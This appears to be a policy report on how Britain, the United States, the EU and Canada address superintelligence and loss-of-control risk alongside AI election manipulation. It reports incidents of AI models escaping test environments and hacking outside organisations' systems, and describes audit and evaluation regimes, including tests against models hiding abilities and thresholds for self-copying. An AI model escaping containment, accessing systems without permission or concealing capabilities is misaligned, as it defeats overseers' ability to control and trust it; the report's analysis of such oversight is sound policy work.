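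In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham called this "a dangerous tipping point" and set out four aims for an international agreement: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check developers' work; and AI should be kept out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on these aims during Britain's presidency in 2027. He will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI.

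The prime minister asked other countries to help keep AI under human control, a year after ministers had stressed the debate and uncertainty around superintelligence. Neither his statement nor Narayan's in September mentioned election manipulation. Woollacott (2026), in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, quotes a description of frontier AI as a question of national security and "also a question of democratic power", but power over AI is a different subject from protecting voters against it.

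No official British plan published so far appears to address superintelligence risk and AI manipulation together. The government's analysis of chronic risks, which covers both AI and disinformation, comes closest, but it assigns no tasks.

The UK already has institutions that could connect superintelligence risk more closely with AI manipulation. The AI Security Institute studies both persuasion and loss of control. The Cabinet Office published Narayan's September statement and also produces the risk register, which gained an entry for democratic interference in July. Narayan said he was working closely with the security minister, whose post traditionally includes chairing the Defending Democracy Taskforce, but he described their joint work as cyber security. If the reporting rules also focus on cyber security, a hospital might have to report an AI agent that got into its network, while a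 company whose agent opened thousands of fake accounts during an election might not have to report it.

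## The United States

In 2024 the US government had four main teams working on foreign interference in politics. By the end of August 2025 the Trump administration had closed, frozen or broken up all four. Over the following year it paid more and more attention to powerful AI, but mostly to what AI could do to computer networks.

### What existed in 2024

On 24 October 2024 a video spread online that seemed to show someone in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, tearing up mail-in ballots for Donald Trump. The next day the FBI, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) announced that Russian actors had made it. It seems to have been an ordinary staged video.

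Officials had also dealt with AI. That July the Justice Department disrupted a Russian network of 968 accounts on X, whose operators used AI software to invent people who appeared to be American. After the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that existing robocall law covered AI voices and fined the political consultant responsible $6 million. Intelligence officials told reporters in September that AI was speeding up foreign influence operations but had not yet transformed them, which fits researchers' counts of fakes that year.

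President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI on the day the Bucks County video appeared. In it he warned that misuse of AI could undermine democratic institutions and strengthen authoritarian governments, but the practical instructions were about other dangers. The AI Safety Institute, then a new body in the Commerce Department, was to test at least two frontier models before release, with the companies' agreement. It would check whether a model could help with cyber attacks or with biological and chemical weapons, carry out malicious acts on its own, or automate the building of other models that could do these things. The last two risks come close to loss of control. Persuasion wasn't on the list, although the institute could add other risks.

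The memorandum named both concerns but assigned work on only one. That was defensible in 2024 because other federal teams were already working on manipulation.

### The closures of 2025

On his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, Trump signed an order on free speech and "federal censorship". He accused the Biden administration of pressing social media companies to suppress lawful speech in the name of fighting misinformation, and he barred federal staff from abridging Americans' free speech. The order did not itself close any teams, but Trump's appointees and acting agency heads closed teams over the next seven months.

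| Team | Work in 2024 | What happened in 2025 | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI Foreign Influence Task Force | Investigated covert foreign campaigns and warned technology companies about them | Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded it on 5 February | To free resources and end "risks of further weaponization" |
| CISA's election security staff | Helped state and local officials protect voting systems and answer false claims | In February CISA's acting leaders put staff on leave and paused the work, then stopped funding an information-sharing centre for election offices | To review whether the agency had strayed into policing speech |
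| The State Department's office against foreign information manipulation | Exposed foreign propaganda aimed at other countries | Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed it on 16 April | It had spent public money on censoring Americans |
| ODNI's Foreign Malign Influence Center | Brought together intelligence on foreign influence | Director Tulsi Gabbard announced on 20 August that other offices would absorb its main functions | It duplicated other work, and the previous administration had used it to justify suppressing speech |

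Free speech was the main reason, but Gabbard was also cutting her whole office by more than 40%. Congress had a part too. The State Department office had replaced the Global Engagement Center, which shut in December 2024 because Congress let its legal authority lapse.

In her memo, Bondi also told prosecutors to reserve criminal charges under the foreign agent laws for conduct resembling traditional espionage. In September 2024 the Justice Department had charged two employees of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, with secretly channelling nearly $10 million to an American company that published political videos. Under the new limit, prosecutors might not bring a similar case.

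Defenders of the closures can point to real cases. In 2020 CISA forwarded election officials' complaints about posts to social media companies, and Americans had written many of those posts. Mark Zuckerberg wrote to Congress in 2024 that Biden officials had repeatedly pressed Meta to remove material about COVID-19, including humour and satire. He also wrote that Facebook had wrongly limited the spread of a *New York Post* story about the Biden family in 2020, after the FBI warned of a possible Russian operation. The State Department funded the Global Disinformation Index, a British organisation that rated several conservative American news sites as risky places to advertise. Foreign operators copy American arguments and sometimes pay Americans to make them, so a team that monitors foreigners can easily end up judging what Americans say.

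Critics reply that most of these abuses happened elsewhere or had already stopped. CISA had stopped forwarding posts by the 2022 midterms. The pressure over COVID-19 came largely from the White House, and the State Department's grant to the index was for work abroad. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge because the plaintiffs lacked standing, without deciding whether officials had broken the law. James Rubin, a former head of the Global Engagement Center, called the closure of its successor a form of unilateral disarmament. State election chiefs from both parties asked the government to keep CISA's security checks and training, which had little to do with speech. Critics also doubt the administration's motive, because in April 2025 Trump ordered an investigation of Chris Krebs, who led CISA in 2020 and had rejected Trump's claims of a rigged election.

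The defenders' evidence is a good argument for strict limits on private contact between officials and platforms. It is a weaker argument for ending the analysis itself, since the agencies responded to the Bucks County video by telling the public who had made it. But the *New York Post* episode shows that a warning can lead platforms to suppress a true story even when nobody asks them to remove it, so public attribution would also need safeguards.

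Nobody has measured how the closures affected the 2026 midterms. OpenAI exposed the Iranian operation with the invented reporters that autumn, which it could do because the operatives had used ChatGPT. The company would have had a much harder time spotting operatives who ran an open model on their own computers.

The administration hasn't opposed every rule on AI fakes. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes without the subject's consent and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. The act would help a politician targeted by a pornographic deepfake, but not one targeted by a faked speech.

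### From "dominance" to the National Security Strategy

Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI on his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179, which directed officials to review everything done under the old order and drop whatever stood in the way of American "dominance" in AI. The new order doesn't cover loss of control or AGI. Its closest reference to manipulation is a demand for AI systems free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

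The demand that AI be free of ideological bias deserves more attention than people who worry about manipulation usually give it. A chatbot whose owner has secretly tilted it towards one party would be a clear case of AI manipulation. In July 2025 Trump turned the demand into a rule for federal purchasing. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the rule as keeping ideologically biased models out of government. But it applies only to AI that the government uses, so it does not stop owners from slanting the chatbots that voters use.

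In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The center kept its work on cyber attacks and on biological and chemical weapons.

The AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, quotes its opening claim that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance" and explains that the White House then saw China as the main rival and a hands-off policy as the best way to win.

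The plan mostly pulls back from addressing manipulation. It recommends deleting references to misinformation from the government's voluntary guidance on managing AI risk, and its section on deepfakes is about forged evidence in court, a real but separate problem. The plan does better on control. The White House conceded that developers often can't explain why a model produces a particular output, and recommended a research programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), methods of controlling AI, and ways to make it harder to trick. It also wanted frontier models tested for cyber and weapons risks, but the plan does not cover AGI.

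The National Security Strategy of November 2025 lists "destructive propaganda and influence operations" among the kinds of hostile foreign influence from which Americans need protection. It also warns that the government must never abuse its powers under the guise of "protecting our democracy". The White House thus used a phrase that closely describes the purpose of democratic security policy as an example of a pretext. On AI, the strategy's goal is for American technology and standards to lead the world. Like the British strategy of the same year, it leaves out loss of control and AGI.

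A month later, Trump's order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) set up a Justice Department team to challenge state AI laws that the administration considers obstructive. The order links AI leadership to national security and to "dominance across many domains". By then more than half the states had laws on political deepfakes, and with the federal teams gone, these laws were much of the protection that remained. Most of them apply to the people who make or spread the fakes, not to AI developers, so they may not be the order's main target. They also face an obstacle in the courts, where a federal judge in August 2025 struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes because it violated the First Amendment. A Democratic state had passed that law, so the conflict between free speech and protection from fakes would exist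 under any president.

### Why the policy changed in June 2026

Until 2026 the administration treated rules on advanced AI as a handicap in the AI race. Klare attributes the change partly to models that got around their programmers' limits and to two episodes involving Anthropic.

In a contract dispute in February, Anthropic insisted that the Pentagon not use its model Claude to run autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that only the Pentagon could decide how to use the AI it bought, and declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which largely shut it out of federal contracts. The dispute went to court.

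The second was Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that a hostile user could do serious damage with it. Anthropic and the government tried at first to restrict access. Experts soon realised that other companies, some of them Chinese, had similar capabilities or soon would. Klare quotes Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official for cyber policy, who thought China might be closer to its own Mythos than many American policymakers hoped. If so, restricting one model would give only brief protection, and defenders would have to find and repair the flaws before attackers could exploit them.

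Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order directs the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, to decide when a system is powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then submit such a model for government review before release, so that any flaws the reviewers find can be fixed. The order also sets up a clearinghouse for the government and companies to share information about software vulnerabilities.

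All of this is voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that the order stops short of licensing or compulsory approval. It also finds that several of the order's tasks resemble those in the Biden order that Trump had rescinded. In practice, companies may have less choice than the order suggests. Two weeks after Trump signed it, the House of Lords heard that the US government had brought about the abrupt withdrawal of two of Anthropic's models.

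Nearly all the risks in the order concern security in the narrow sense. Its statement of policy (Federal Register, 2026) promises to protect computer systems from "external threats" and American ideas from theft, and to develop the country's AI capabilities. The statement doesn't cover manipulation or loss of control, and it doesn't refer to AGI. In the order's opening section, reproduced in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump still credits American success partly to a refusal to stifle AI with "overly burdensome regulation".

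The order's choice of risks affects voters. For example, it directs prosecutors to give priority to AI crimes under the laws on identity fraud, hacking and wire fraud. Wire fraud law protects money and property, so a person could be charged under it for cloning a candidate's voice to pocket donations, but probably not for using the same clone to send voters to the wrong polling station.

The national security memorandum came four days later. It directs defence and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to test it rigorously for reliability and security. The testing gives some protection against misbehaving models inside government, whatever officials call the problem. According to Klare, the memorandum also bans the use of advanced AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" against Americans, and lets agencies drop suppliers whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with administration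 policy. Klare mentions no provisions on election manipulation or AGI.

People who fear that AI will concentrate power could see the memorandum as either reducing or increasing that risk. The ban is useful, but it lets the government decide what it has authorised. A supplier that refuses certain uses is another check on the government, and the memorandum discourages such refusals. But a company has no democratic mandate to decide how an army works, and Congress or the courts would be a better check than either the ban or a supplier's refusal.

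### A new name for the same technology

Trump first proposed the name "super intelligence" at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". About 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence". Stanciuc reports that the order Trump signed on 29 September cites no other consultation.

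The order applies to letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy papers, but exempts existing rules, contracts and grants. It uses the definition of AI in existing law, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to pursue goals set by people.

The new name therefore isn't a finding that superintelligence exists, is near or is dangerous. The White House said it changed the name because "artificial intelligence" implies a mere copy of human thinking. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), described the order as an attempt to rebrand AI "amid calls to rein in its development". If Politico is right, the name was meant to reassure people, and it isn't evidence that Washington has accepted the warnings about superintelligence.

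It also means that a federal analyst who wants to warn about AI far beyond human ability now has to explain first that the warning isn't about all AI. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had until 28 November to draft the new legal definition, which would help if it kept the two meanings apart.

### The accord and the Force

On the day of the renaming, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Unlike the order, it deals with risks. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

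1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release.
2. A separate team inside the company confirms that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The accord lists cyber, biological and chemical risks, and states that models should not hack or access systems in unintended ways. That last provision is the closest the administration has come to a policy on loss of control. It came after Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and after OpenAI and Meta disclosed similar escapes.

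The accord's specific commitments again omit manipulation. A model that broke into a voter database would clearly violate the accord. One that talked a clerk into handing over the password might also violate it, if an auditor counted that as unintended access. But a model that misled voters throughout the autumn would break none of the specific commitments unless its developer's internal controls treated this as misbehaviour.

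The accord creates no legal duties. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. The signatories agreed that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. They already disagree about how much they have achieved. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's head Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

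The same day, the *New York Times* gave a reason to doubt self-policing when it reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Under the accord, an outside auditor and a board committee should hear about such warnings, but they may not be able to make executives act on them, because nobody outside the company can enforce the agreement.

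On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it, and Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. The Force is meant to coordinate federal efforts so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and to protect Americans' interests. Trump did not say what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

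Clayton's office broke up the Foreign Malign Influence Center a year earlier. Ferguson opened an inquiry in 2025 into whether technology companies censor their users. Clayton and Ferguson could still take up election manipulation, but the announcement doesn't require it. Trump wants the Force to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, AI companies and the operators of critical infrastructure. He didn't mention election officials, but they may be able to take part as operators of critical infrastructure, which has officially included voting systems since 2017.

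### Whether slowing down is dangerous

Once a government treats leadership in AI as a security need, anything that slows AI down looks like a threat. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned of this in a 2018 paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, arguing that talk of a race is risky even if nobody is racing, because it encourages developers to cut corners on safety and makes it harder to discuss alternatives calmly. Yoshua Bengio later made a similar point about racing an adversary. Talk of dominance could also alarm rivals. By the reasoning in *Superintelligence Strategy*, they would have grounds to sabotage a project that threatened to leave them powerless.

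The American documents partly support this criticism. They include safety measures mostly where these also help the country compete or defend itself. The accord treats misbehaving models as a hacking problem and omits manipulation, which the administration tends to regard as a speech issue.

The administration replies that the competition is real. Trump argues that restrictions could hand the advantage to China, according to The American Bazaar's *Trump creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to coordinate US AI strategy* (2026). Vance told a Paris summit in February 2025 that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Officials can now add that they have introduced pre-release reviews and an accord on audits without slowing anyone down.

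This reply is convincing for cyber attacks. If Chinese developers are about to have a model like Mythos, an American pause would leave the flaws in American software and take away the best tool for finding them. The reply is much less convincing for loss of control, because developers gain no lead over anyone by building a system they can't control.

A made-up example shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of building a very powerful system before its rival, and whoever builds it first has a 10% chance of losing control of it. The overall chance of losing control is then 10%, and the chance that the rival ends up with a system it can control is 18%. Now suppose the United States spends an extra year on safety, which halves its own risk to 5% but cuts its chance of being first to 60%.

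| | Someone loses control | Rival is first and keeps control |
|---|---|---|
| United States hurries | 10% | 18% |
| United States alone takes an extra year | 7% | 36% |
| Both take an extra year | 5% | 19% |

Slowing AI development alone makes sense for the United States only if losing control of AI would be more than six times as bad as having a rival in charge. People who expect loss of control to cause human extinction would therefore support slowing down alone, while those who expect a serious but limited accident would not. Nearly everyone should prefer slowing down to hurrying if both countries do it.

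At least on numbers like these, the administration has a reasonable case against slowing down alone, but a weaker one against looking for an agreement. The language of dominance makes an agreement harder to seek. The difficulty with an agreement is checking that the other side complies. Some advocates of an international halt concede that the United States would lose its lead under one and that inspections could expose secrets.

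### What the new Congress could change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, after a campaign in which AI-made advertisements had become common. They take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged that strong legislation had become much more likely but noted that any bill would still need Trump's signature. If he vetoed it, supporters would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override him.

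Congressional committees can investigate without the president's permission. They could ask Clayton what the Force is allowed to do and who now does the work of the Foreign Malign Influence Center. They could also find out whether election offices noticed the loss of CISA's help during the midterms, which would add evidence to the debate. Reviving the teams is harder. Congress can include funding for them in a spending bill, but Trump could veto it, and agency heads who believe this work leads to censorship would be in charge of carrying it out.

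Two bills from the outgoing Congress suggest what legislation might look like. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would ban knowingly distributing deceptive AI-made recordings of candidates for federal office. A Senate committee approved an earlier version in 2024, but it went no further. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers of the most advanced systems to submit them to an Energy Department testing programme before release, and the dangers it covers include loss of control. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, sponsored both bills, each with a Democrat, so concern about one danger evidently hasn't stopped him from acting on the other. Both bills lapse when that Congress ends and would have to be reintroduced.

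The first bill would probably face the same free-speech challenge that defeated California's law, and the second contradicts Trump's preference for voluntary review. A law based on the accord has better prospects, because six large companies have accepted outside audits in principle and the president has praised them for it. Such a law would give auditors some legal force against hacking and weapons risks, but it would do little for voters unless Congress added manipulation to the risks it covers.

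## The European Union, Canada and Australia

EU law lists harmful manipulation and loss of control together among the risks that AI companies must assess, but the EU's plan for protecting democracy covers only manipulation. In Canada, the department that serves the prime minister receives information on both subjects, but in separate documents, one covering the coming weeks and the other the coming years. Australia's Senate studied AI and elections closely in 2024, and in 2026 the government had to respond after an AI agent broke into a health data portal.

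### The European Democracy Shield

The European Commission's *European Democracy Shield* (2025) has three priorities: protecting public debate from information manipulation, strengthening elections and independent media, and helping citizens to recognise manipulation and take part in politics. The Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief presented the plan in November 2025. Luise Quaritsch, a policy fellow at the Jacques Delors Centre in Berlin, counted roughly 50 actions in it. Quaritsch points out in *The European Democracy Shield* (2025) that most of them are promises to coordinate better or to write guidance.

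The main new body is the European Centre for Democratic Resilience. EU institutions and member states will use it to share information about hostile campaigns, train staff and build an early warning system. Countries that hope to join the EU can also take part. If Romanian officials found a network of fake accounts, for example, they could warn Moldova before the operators reused it there. But member states join voluntarily. The Commission will run the centre, although the European Parliament wanted an independent agency.

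The European Commission warns that AI can "severely impact the democratic space, including electoral processes". It mentions deepfakes, other AI-generated content and bots that make divisive posts look popular. It wants better detection and labelling of AI content, and perhaps an icon to show users that they are dealing with a real person. It will also write guidance on AI in elections and encourage political parties to make voluntary commitments based on it. The Commission's model is Moldova, which held an election in September 2025 despite cyber attacks, vote buying and widespread AI-generated content. Before the vote, the EU ran a simulated disinformation and cyber attack with the Moldovan authorities, and four large platforms gave local groups a direct way to report problems.

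The Shield doesn't mention AGI, superintelligence or loss of control. In describing the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, the Commission includes the duty to label artificial content but leaves out the rules for the most capable models. Those rules require companies to assess whether a model could manipulate large populations, which would have been useful for election officials to know. The European AI Office, which enforces those rules, will help write the election guidance, so its staff will at least meet election officials.

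### Criticism from opposite directions

Quaritsch thinks the Shield is too weak for the threats it describes. About 15 of its actions are guidance or recommendations with no legal force. She argues that such measures help people who break the rules by accident, but people who undermine democracy usually do it on purpose. For example, a voluntary promise on AI is unlikely to change the behaviour of far-right parties that already use AI-generated content to stir up voters. She also doubts that the new centre will add much to the existing Rapid Alert System, which has a poor reputation.

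Part of the weakness comes from the limits of the EU's powers. Elections are a national responsibility, so the Commission has had to base its laws on political advertising and foreign lobbying on its authority over the single market. Quaritsch thinks it has used up most of what that authority allows. She would rather it enforce the laws it has, especially the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to reduce risks to elections. The Commission issued its first fine under that act, against X, in December 2025, two years after opening the investigation.

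Quaritsch also thinks the focus on disinformation itself is excessive and takes attention away from covert party funding, bribery and governments that undermine their own country's media. She writes that a small share of social media users consume most false information, and that repeated warnings about it make people distrust reliable news too. If she is right, removing superintelligence from the agenda wouldn't by itself direct money to the most serious present harms.

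Campaigners for democracy have responded more favourably to the European Democracy Shield. In *The European Democracy Shield A First Step Toward Stronger Democratic Resilience* (2025), the European Partnership for Democracy welcomes the place it gives to candidate countries and the new priority for democracy in the funds that help them prepare for membership.

The opposite complaint, that Europe is censoring speech, comes mostly from the United States. Speaking in Munich in February 2025, months before the Shield appeared, Vice President JD Vance criticised European speech rules and the annulment of Romania's election. Republican lawmakers have attacked the Digital Services Act as a threat to free speech. In December 2025 the State Department barred entry to Thierry Breton, a former commissioner closely associated with that act, and four European campaigners against online hate and disinformation.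 Quaritsch cites reports that the Commission softened the Shield's wording to avoid offending Washington.

Most of the Shield is training, funding and advice, none of which can remove a post. Two of its plans deserve scrutiny on free speech grounds. One is a list of common criteria for acting against "rogue" media from outside the EU, since a government could apply that label to outlets it merely dislikes. The other is user verification, which the Commission describes as voluntary. If most accounts carried a badge, readers might distrust anonymous critics who have good reasons not to identify themselves. The power to fine platforms comes from the Digital Services Act, so the free speech objection applies more to that law than to the Shield.

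### Manipulation and loss of control in one code

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those "with systemic risk". The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. In July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, which companies can use to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, but the act also binds companies that don't sign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined.

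The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* names four risks that every signatory must assess. Two are help with cyber attacks and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The others are the two at issue here:

- **Loss of control:** people lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".
- **Harmful manipulation:** a model enables someone to distort what people believe or do, by targeting "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers" with persuasion, deception or personalised messages.

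This definition is broader than the EU's concept of FIMI, because the manipulator could be a domestic party or a company. "High-stakes decision-makers" would also include the officials and engineers who oversee AI, the people whom the argument from continuity mainly concerns. The word "enables" suggests a human manipulator, so deception by the model for its own ends fits better under loss of control, where the code lists deception among the possible causes.

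A company goes through the same steps for both risks:

1. It writes scenarios of how the model could cause the harm.
2. It tests the model, using methods that make it harder for the model to hide its abilities, and usually brings in independent evaluators as well.
3. It estimates how probable and how severe the harm is. The estimate can be a number or a verbal rating such as "critical".
4. It compares the results with measurable levels of capability that it has defined, at least one of which the model hasn't reached.
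5. If the risk is unacceptable, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again before going ahead. It may have to restrict a model, withdraw it or never release it.
6. It sends the AI Office a report on all this before putting the model on the market.

Suppose a company sets two risk levels for its models. A model reaches the manipulation level when it persuades people as well as a trained canvasser, and the control level when it can copy itself to an outside computer without anyone noticing. If a new model reaches only the manipulation level, the company might have to block bulk political messaging and test whether users can get round the block. It wouldn't need extra safeguards against self-copying yet, but it would have to estimate when one of its models was likely to reach the control level. Governments with short planning periods could use that forecast.

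The weakness is that each company sets its own levels. It has to justify them to the AI Office and allow a margin for error, but two companies could still set very different ones. Levels are especially hard to set for persuasion because honest and dishonest campaigns both want a persuasive model, whereas everyone can agree that a model shouldn't copy itself onto other people's computers.

The code also leaves out much of what election officials face. A systemic risk has to be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Cloning a voice to tell people to stay at home on polling day doesn't require such capabilities, and neither does persuasion by a small open model like the one that Hackenburg and colleagues improved. The election monitoring group Democracy Reporting International has asked for the rules to cover more than extreme risks. The code goes a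 little way towards this, because companies also have to consider other possible risks, such as harm to democratic processes, limits on free expression and concentrated power. But a company can conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of these kinds, whereas it can't skip the four risks that the code names.

A practical reason to keep the list of mandatory risks short is that a longer one would give the AI Office's few safety staff more reports to read. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter assumed that it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, yet they were already worried about the office's capacity. They wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 people, and they pointed out that Britain's AI Security Institute had recruited leading specialists through higher pay and faster hiring, even though it has no regulation to enforce.

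### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information and, for serious breaches, impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August.

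Loss of control soon became the focus. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the office questioned OpenAI about an agent that had escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The office also questioned Anthropic about a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the office considered the documents insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

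A Commission spokesman had been blunter in September, when he told AI companies to "get their house in order" and said that the EU could restrict, withdraw or even recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would protect European users from a model on the market, but would be less useful against a system misbehaving inside an American laboratory.

That is a serious gap, since the incidents that British ministers described in September all happened during testing or development. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers such cases. The act regulates companies that place models on the European market, and a model under test may not be on any market yet. The code is clearer, because its signatories accept that they should assess risks throughout a model's life, including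 before release. If the act does not cover models under test, the EU's best rule on loss of control during development may be voluntary.

At a meeting in November, the AI Office also presented a review of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the two researchers who warned in 2018 about describing AI development as a race, chairs the act's scientific panel, which advises the office.

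### What the amendments changed

The EU amended the AI Act days before enforcement began. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, treated the two concerns unequally. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley.

The rules for the most capable models remained largely unchanged. A Record of Record summary, written before the law was adopted, lists the core duties of general-purpose model developers among the provisions the agreement did not change. The AI Office also gained power. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the office now has sole responsibility for AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model. That would normally include ChatGPT, so one office can examine both the model and the chatbot that voters use.

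Amendments to the EU's AI Act have weakened protection against manipulation, at least for a while. The original act classes AI meant to influence an election or people's votes as high-risk and requires testing, record-keeping and human oversight. It exempts tools that only help a campaign with organisation or logistics. The amendments moved the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), so elections held before the new deadlines will go ahead without these safeguards.

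Companies whose AI generators were already on the market by August 2026 also got more time to mark their output as artificial. The Slovenian regulator AKOS notes that people who use AI to make deepfakes get no such delay and still have to disclose them. A mark built in by the generator would have been most useful when someone fakes a rival's voice, because that person won't disclose the fake as an honest campaign would.

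None of this proves that concern about loss of control displaced concern about manipulation. The high-risk category also covers recruitment, credit scoring and many other uses, and the stated purpose of the amendments was to make the act simpler to apply. Businesses had pressed for more time across the whole category, and the delay applied to election tools along with the rest.

### Canada's five futures

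On 26 March 2025, about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met for a day in Ottawa to discuss what AI might be like in 2030. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, organised the workshop with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister and cabinet. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota concluded that governments must prepare for a full range of possibilities, including AGI or superintelligence within five years.

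They considered five possible speeds of AI improvement, two degrees of human control over AI and three possible numbers of developers at the frontier. These combine into 30 possible futures, from which they chose five.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| AI stall | Slightly better than in 2026 and easier to control | Misuse, including deepfakes and automated manipulation |
| Precarious precipice | Better than people at many tasks, but short of AGI | People gradually lose their influence over decisions |
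| Hypercompetition | Two or more superintelligences that people can control | War between their owners |
| Hyperpower | One superintelligence that people can control | Worldwide tyranny |
| Rogue superintelligence | At least one superintelligence that nobody can control | The end of humanity |

They preferred extreme futures because governments had neglected them, not because they thought those futures likely. They included two with a controllable superintelligence mainly because some companies and policymakers hope for one. They themselves consider human control of a superintelligence highly unlikely if it arrives soon.

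Their main argument is that, given the stakes, ignoring AGI or superintelligence would be irresponsible even if the chance of either arriving within five years were only 5%. A 5% chance is quite high by the standards of emergency planning, on the boundary between scores of 3 and 4 on the British scale. But this is the chance that the technology will exist, and the chance of a disaster would be lower.

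Manipulation appears among the dangers of the mildest scenario, in which AI remains much like today's. This placement makes sense if AI's persuasiveness is levelling off. It could mislead readers who stop there, because people in the four scenarios with faster AI progress could still make deepfakes and propaganda, using better tools.

### What Canadian officials expected of the election

In the same month as the workshop, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security published an updated assessment of threats to the country's democratic process. It judged that China, Russia and Iran would very likely use AI in attempts to interfere with the next general election, but that AI-enabled activity was very unlikely to fundamentally undermine the result. During the campaign for the 28 April election, a federal task force exposed an operation on the Chinese platform WeChat that spread stories about the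 prime minister, Mark Carney, though such coordinated posting doesn't depend on AI.

The two documents don't contradict each other. The cyber centre was judging the intentions of known states over the next few weeks, while the workshop was looking five years ahead at systems nobody had yet built.

In January 2025 Justice Marie-Josée Hogue, who led a public inquiry into foreign interference, called information manipulation "the single biggest risk to our democracy" and described it as existential. She meant that it threatened the survival of Canadian democracy. Cass-Beggs and da Mota use the same word for a rogue superintelligence, but they mean a threat to the survival of humanity. A minister who heard both warnings in one week could easily think that officials were ranking the same kind of danger differently.

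Canada is well placed to resolve this. The Privy Council Office, which helped to run the workshop, already has a role in protecting elections, because the civil servant who heads it sits on the panel of five that decides whether to alert the public to interference during an election campaign. But the workshop was a foresight exercise, and the published report reflects its authors' views and doesn't commit the government to anything.

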